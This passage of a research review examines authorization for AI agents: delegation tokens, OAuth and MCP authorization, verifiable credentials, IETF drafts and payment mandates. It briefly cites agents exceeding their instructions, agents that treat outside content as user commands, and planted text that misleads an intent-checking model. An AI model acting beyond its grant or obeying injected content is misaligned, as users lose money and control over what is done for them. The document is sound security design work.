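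The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who had to approve each action and 54% for those helped by the model. This was mainly because the rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the system asked. They saw fewer prompts than the people who had to approve each action, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the result. Writing the rules may have made them less cautious, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and the session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to measure the effect of months of prompts.

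Even so, the result is a problem for South and colleagues' plan to combine firm policies with prompts for sensitive cases. A "never" rule blocked every action it covered, but few people chose one. Users may also need information that a policy doesn't show them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether the rules allowed an action, but also whether it matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it.

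### When the grant misses what the user meant

A model could translate a sentence perfectly and still produce the wrong permission, because the sentence may leave out something important. In their position paper *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "authorization-execution gap" to mean the difference between what a principal intends to authorize and what the agent does. They trace this gap to three sources: incomplete instructions, outside content that the agent treats as if it came from the user, and limits that get lost when one agent hands work to another.

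In their example, a user asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston the next morning for under $250. One agent chooses an 8 a.m. departure and another finds an economy ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking the original budget, so the user pays $263. The request doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the listed fare or the final charge, or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies.

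Wu and colleagues conclude that a single check at the start can't be enough, because much of the gap appears while the agent is working. They want further checks when the agent takes in outside content, acts, saves information or hands over work. They accept that human approval is useful but argue that it can't guarantee later steps will stay within the user's intentions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing. Its benchmark, built from real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, gives separate scores for whether the agent finished the task and whether it overstepped, since an agent can do both.

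The flight example partly supports South and colleagues. If the delegation token had contained a $250 limit on the final charge and the booking service had enforced it, the purchase would have failed. But if the model had translated "under $250" into a limit on the listed fare, the service could have followed the rule exactly and still charged $263. Wu and colleagues' check on each action has the same weakness, because it compares the action with the agent's interpretation of the request. Their proposal to settle unclear points before the agent starts is more promising. One question about taxes and fees would have been enough, though the agent would have had to recognise that the request was ambiguous.

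## Was OAuth the right base, and what has been built since?

South and colleagues built on OAuth and OpenID Connect because much of the web already uses them. A booking site that accepts Google logins has some of the code it would need to check an agent's tokens, and its users have seen approval screens before. But the choice has drawbacks, and South and colleagues list most of them.

### The costs of building on OAuth

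The most visible drawback is repeated sign-ins. If Ana's agent works with ten services, she may have to sign in and approve access ten times, as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could skip the full procedure and just present its delegation token, but the service would have less assurance that the token is recent and valid.

Privacy is a more serious problem. The OpenID Provider takes part in each login, so it can see which services Ana's agent uses and when. A company such as Google could combine these records into a detailed profile of her. South and colleagues suggest sharing fewer logs and giving the agent a different identifier at each service, but the identifiers wouldn't hide much from the provider, which assigns them.

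OpenID Connect also works less well between organisations, because their providers have to recognise each other first. If 1,000 providers arranged this in pairs, they would need almost 500,000 agreements. A federation that vouches for its members would reduce that number, but somebody has to run it and the providers have to join.

In the ICML version, South and colleagues add that the design could entrench the largest identity providers. They also accept that its complexity could discourage adoption and that smaller developers may prefer makeshift solutions.

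### Verifiable credentials and GNAP

The issuer of a verifiable credential signs a statement once, and the holder decides where to show it. A service can check the signature with the issuer's public key, so the issuer needn't learn where the credential was used. Some formats also let the holder reveal only part of the statement. For example, Ana's agent could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

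South and colleagues concede that verifiable credentials could meet the same requirements with less overhead and better privacy. They still prefer OpenID Connect as the base because it has well-tested ways to renew tokens, revoke them and restrict them to one recipient. They also suggest combining the two, for example by putting a credential that describes the agent inside its Agent-ID token.

South and colleagues mention the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP) only briefly, as a possible replacement for OAuth. In GNAP, an application negotiates with an authorization server for the access it needs. The server normally ties each token to a key that the application holds, which protects against token theft. The January 2025 design doesn't guarantee this protection.

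| | OAuth with OpenID Connect | Verifiable credentials | GNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The provider can see which services the agent uses | The issuer needn't learn where the agent shows the credential | The authorization server still sees each grant |
| Maturity | Very widely used | The web standards body W3C approved version 2.0 in May 2025, but fewer services accept them | An IETF standard since October 2024, with few deployments |
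| Revocation | The provider can stop renewing a token, and services can ask whether it is still valid | Services check a list that the issuer publishes | The server can cancel a grant, but services may have to ask it |

W3C approved a standard for such lists, the *Bitstring Status List*, on the same day as version 2.0. The issuer publishes a long string of bits, one for each credential. A service downloads the whole string, so the issuer can't tell which credential the service is checking. But a service that reuses an old copy will miss recent cancellations, which is the same delay problem that long-lived tokens have.

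OAuth was a reasonable choice for agents that use existing services, since many of those services already accept its tokens. Verifiable credentials are more attractive where two organisations share no provider, and they have matured since South and colleagues wrote. The case for GNAP is the weakest, because services would have to replace working OAuth systems and the central server could still track agents.

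### Is an imperfect system good enough?

South and colleagues reply in the ICML version that "perfect should not be the enemy of good." They argue that even an imperfect system would bring concrete security benefits, start a discussion about managing permissions, and give later work something to improve.

This reply is convincing on security. A token that only lets an agent read a calendar is safer than a cookie that gives access to the whole account, even if Google can see that the agent used the token. The reply is weaker on privacy and the power of large providers, because wider adoption makes both problems worse. Once thousands of sites depend on a few providers, switching to a more private system becomes harder.

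The reply is also a stronger argument for OAuth than for the two new tokens. Ordinary OAuth can already issue a read-only calendar token that expires. The new tokens also identify the agent and prove who delegated to it, but services benefit from this only once they check for it.

### Who took up the proposal?

In the ICML version, South and colleagues report a growing number of prototypes for agent authentication. They say some of these responded to their preprint, but don't say which. Many of the prototypes used MCP or A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Most handled login and basic scopes but did little to identify the agent itself, and they often relied on a single approval in the browser.

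The proposal's influence through South's own career is better documented. Michael Grinich, the founder of the authentication company WorkOS, found South's paper on agent identity and contacted South through Twitter, according to the company's *The Future of Agent Identity Is Already Here* (2025). South became WorkOS's Head of AI Agents & MCP in April 2025 and moved to Anthropic, which created MCP, in December, according to South's website, *AI Agents + MCP + Security*.

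In their later face-scan scheme, Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar keep the proposal's delegation token but try to strengthen its link to the human user. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues cite the proposal as related work in *Provable Authority* (2026) and describe a different system, which their company, ChainIT, developed for payments.

Even when an agent has a valid grant, ChainIT's system checks its current authority against the organisation's records just before each payment and reserves the money from the agent's budget. It then issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. If someone changes the amount or the payee, the credential no longer matches. The same records govern payments by employees, and the agent never gets unrestricted access to the bank account.

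The reservation step solves the running-total problem with Ana's $600 limit. In one of ChainIT's examples, an agent has $5,000 left for the month and submits two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. The system reserves money for one and rejects the other. But a central system has to approve every payment, so it also sees them all. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that ChainIT's solution can't protect an authorized person who is deceived about an invoice.

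### The OpenID Foundation's whitepaper

The proposal's ideas also reached the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. Its board commissioned a paper on AI agents and identity in April 2025, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page. South was the lead editor of the resulting whitepaper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, published on 7 October. At the time, he was Head of AI Agents at WorkOS, a research fellow with Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative and co-chair of the community group, according to SecurityInformed's *OpenID Foundation* page.

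These roles matter when weighing the whitepaper's conclusions. WorkOS supported the whitepaper by contributing South's time, and it sells the kind of separate authorization service that the whitepaper recommends. However, that recommendation is standard security practice, and the whitepaper has about 20 authors. They include South, Greenwood and Pentland, who also co-wrote the January proposal, so the whitepaper isn't independent confirmation of it.

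The whitepaper's main finding is that OAuth 2.1 works well within one trust domain, such as a company whose systems share an identity provider, while the user is present. An employee's assistant can safely query the company's customer database this way. South and the other authors describe four situations where OAuth may not be enough:

- **Several organisations:** An agent may need both internal sales data and an outside firm's market research. The outside firm can't see or control the systems that establish the agent's identity.
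- **Work without the user present:** A task may outlast its access token or need a permission that the user didn't foresee. An existing OpenID standard can send an approval request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work.
- **Several users:** An agent in a group chat may serve people with different permissions. No popular protocol supports this.
- **Chains of agents:** Besides proof of every handover, the last service needs to confirm that no agent gained permissions along the way.

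Agents that operate a browser bypass the controls that services place on programming interfaces (APIs), because they click buttons and fill in forms as a person would. ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its web requests, and Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF (the body that develops OAuth), would standardise similar signed requests. These signatures identify the operator but not the user's permissions.

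WorkOS was more optimistic that same month, writing in its summary of a talk by South that, for developers selling AI products to companies, "the agent identity problem is already solved." The whitepaper supports that only for the simplest case, in which agents stay inside one company's systems.

### OAuth arrives in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authentication when Anthropic released it in November 2024. It gained an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), ten weeks after South and colleagues' preprint. South's whitepaper attributes the framework to community feedback and technical discussions, although the timing might suggest a connection to the preprint.

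A June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol began requiring an agent's software to name the server it is requesting a token for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another. A revision that November made it easier to ask for permissions as they are needed. An agent can start with permission to read files, for example, and request permission to change them only when a task requires it.

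The protocol's current version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires any server that supports authorization to reject tokens issued for a different server, and forbids it to pass tokens on, but authorization is still optional. The new version also discourages the open registration procedure that South's whitepaper criticised, although Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keeps it for older systems. Instead, an application can identify itself with a web address where its developer publishes details about it. This identifies the software, but not the particular agent working for Ana.

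MCP has also addressed repeated sign-ins, at least for companies. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) says that an extension called Cross App Access shifts authorization from the individual to the organisation. A related feature arrived on 18 June, according to a developer's guide, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). It lets a company's identity provider give an employee access to every approved server with one login.

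This is convenient, but it solves the problem by removing the employee's separate approvals. It also lets one provider see more of the agent's activity, which strengthens the privacy objection. And it does little for Ana, who has no IT department to approve services for her.

### Naming both the user and the agent

A standard way to record that an agent acts for a user existed five years before the proposal. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, became a standard in January 2020. It lets an application trade one token for another that names both the user and the party acting for them. Suppose Ana's agent asks a second agent to choose her seat. The new token could include:

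```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "seat-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-77" }
  }
}
```

Here, the seat agent is acting for Ana, and agent 77 acted before it. Under the standard, services should base their decision on Ana and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. The chain is therefore useful in a log, but doesn't by itself stop the seat agent from receiving too much authority. The service also relies on the authorization server for the whole history, because neither Ana nor agent 77 has signed it.

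Several IETF proposals are meant to fill these gaps. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which a working group may later adopt as a basis for its own work. Only some drafts become published standards. Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a draft's appearance on the OAuth group's agenda doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

| Work | Purpose | Status |
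|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Names the user and the agent in one token | Published standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | Tightens OAuth 2.0 | Working group draft; MCP cites version 13 |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Identifies an application by a web address | Working group draft; MCP cites version 00 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's identity provider arrange access between applications | Working group draft |
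| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | Asks the user to approve a named agent | Individual draft from 2025 |
| Attenuating tokens | Narrows permissions at each handover | Individual draft from 2026 |
| Proof of possession with HTTP Message Signatures | Ties a token to a key, so that a stolen copy is useless alone | Individual draft; the group discussed it in September 2026 |

The draft on acting for users comes closest to the January proposal. When Ana's browser reaches the authorization server, the request names the agent that wants access, so she approves that specific agent. The agent then proves its identity before it receives a token that names both Ana and the agent. This would give the booking site much of what South and colleagues wanted, though the server, rather than Ana, would sign the token.

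Under the draft on attenuating tokens, Agent 77 could give the seat agent a token that only allows it to choose a seat on one booking. The seat agent could narrow that permission further but never widen it. Token exchange can also narrow permissions, but the agent has to contact the authorization server each time. According to South's whitepaper, this adds delay but makes tokens easier to revoke than those that agents can narrow themselves.

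These questions were still open at IETF 127, the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth group met with a group that works on identities for software and discussed the confusion between a program and one running copy of it. Another session, AUDIT, covered delegation and how to trace what agents do. Flanagan describes it as a "Birds of a Feather" session, a format the IETF uses to explore possible new work, so AUDIT was not yet a working group.

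NIST, the US standards agency, is also at an early stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on speeding up the adoption of identity and authorization for agents, and asked for comments on a possible project.

### Which parts of the 2025 design reappear?

Much of the January design now appears in MCP. The agent's software acts as an OAuth client and receives tokens with a limited scope for a particular server. But these are ordinary OAuth features, so MCP may have adopted them without being influenced by the proposal.

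The Agent-ID token has a partial counterpart in OpenID Connect for Agents, a proposal that South's whitepaper describes. It would standardise how an agent states its identity and abilities. MCP's web addresses for applications are much simpler, and a medical portal wouldn't learn from them that an agent can't process video.

Neither MCP's authorization flow nor token exchange uses the user-signed delegation token. In both, the authorization server issues the token, as it does in the appendix to South and colleagues' paper, so users don't need signing keys.

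Signed grants have reappeared in payments, with the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025. According to South's whitepaper, a signed "Intent Mandate" records the user's instructions, and a signed "Cart Mandate" records approval of a specific purchase. If the user authorized a task in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, as long as the purchase exactly meets the user's conditions. Payments may suit signed grants better than most tasks because a price and a payee are easy to state precisely.

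Verifiable credentials have also gained ground outside the main OAuth work. *Your agent has a token. Can it prove why*, from the identity company Vouched, describes KYA-OS, which issues agents a verifiable credential instead of an ordinary token. Vouched donated KYA-OS to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. Both KYA-OS and Google's protocol look like parallel responses to the problem the January paper addressed, rather than work based on that paper.

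### Identity does not reveal intent

Identifying the agent that is calling a service doesn't establish whether the user wanted what it is requesting. Flanagan similarly argues that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether the service should allow it. A service may also be able to verify an agent's authority without identifying who granted it, so collecting more identity information isn't always useful.

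In *AI Agents Need a New Trust Model*, a presentation from the technology company Thales, Duchamps proposes checking intent separately. The authorization server would verify the agent's credentials, apply fixed rules, and then use a language model to judge whether the request fits what the user wanted. This might catch the $110 "arrival pass" that Ana's token allowed. But the model could misinterpret what she wanted or be misled by planted text. South and colleagues chose to rely on fixed rules because of these weaknesses.

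The server would also need to know what Ana wanted, which could be sensitive. Flanagan's example is someone who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. South and colleagues' delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, which could help an airline notice an unsuitable purchase but could also reveal the interview.
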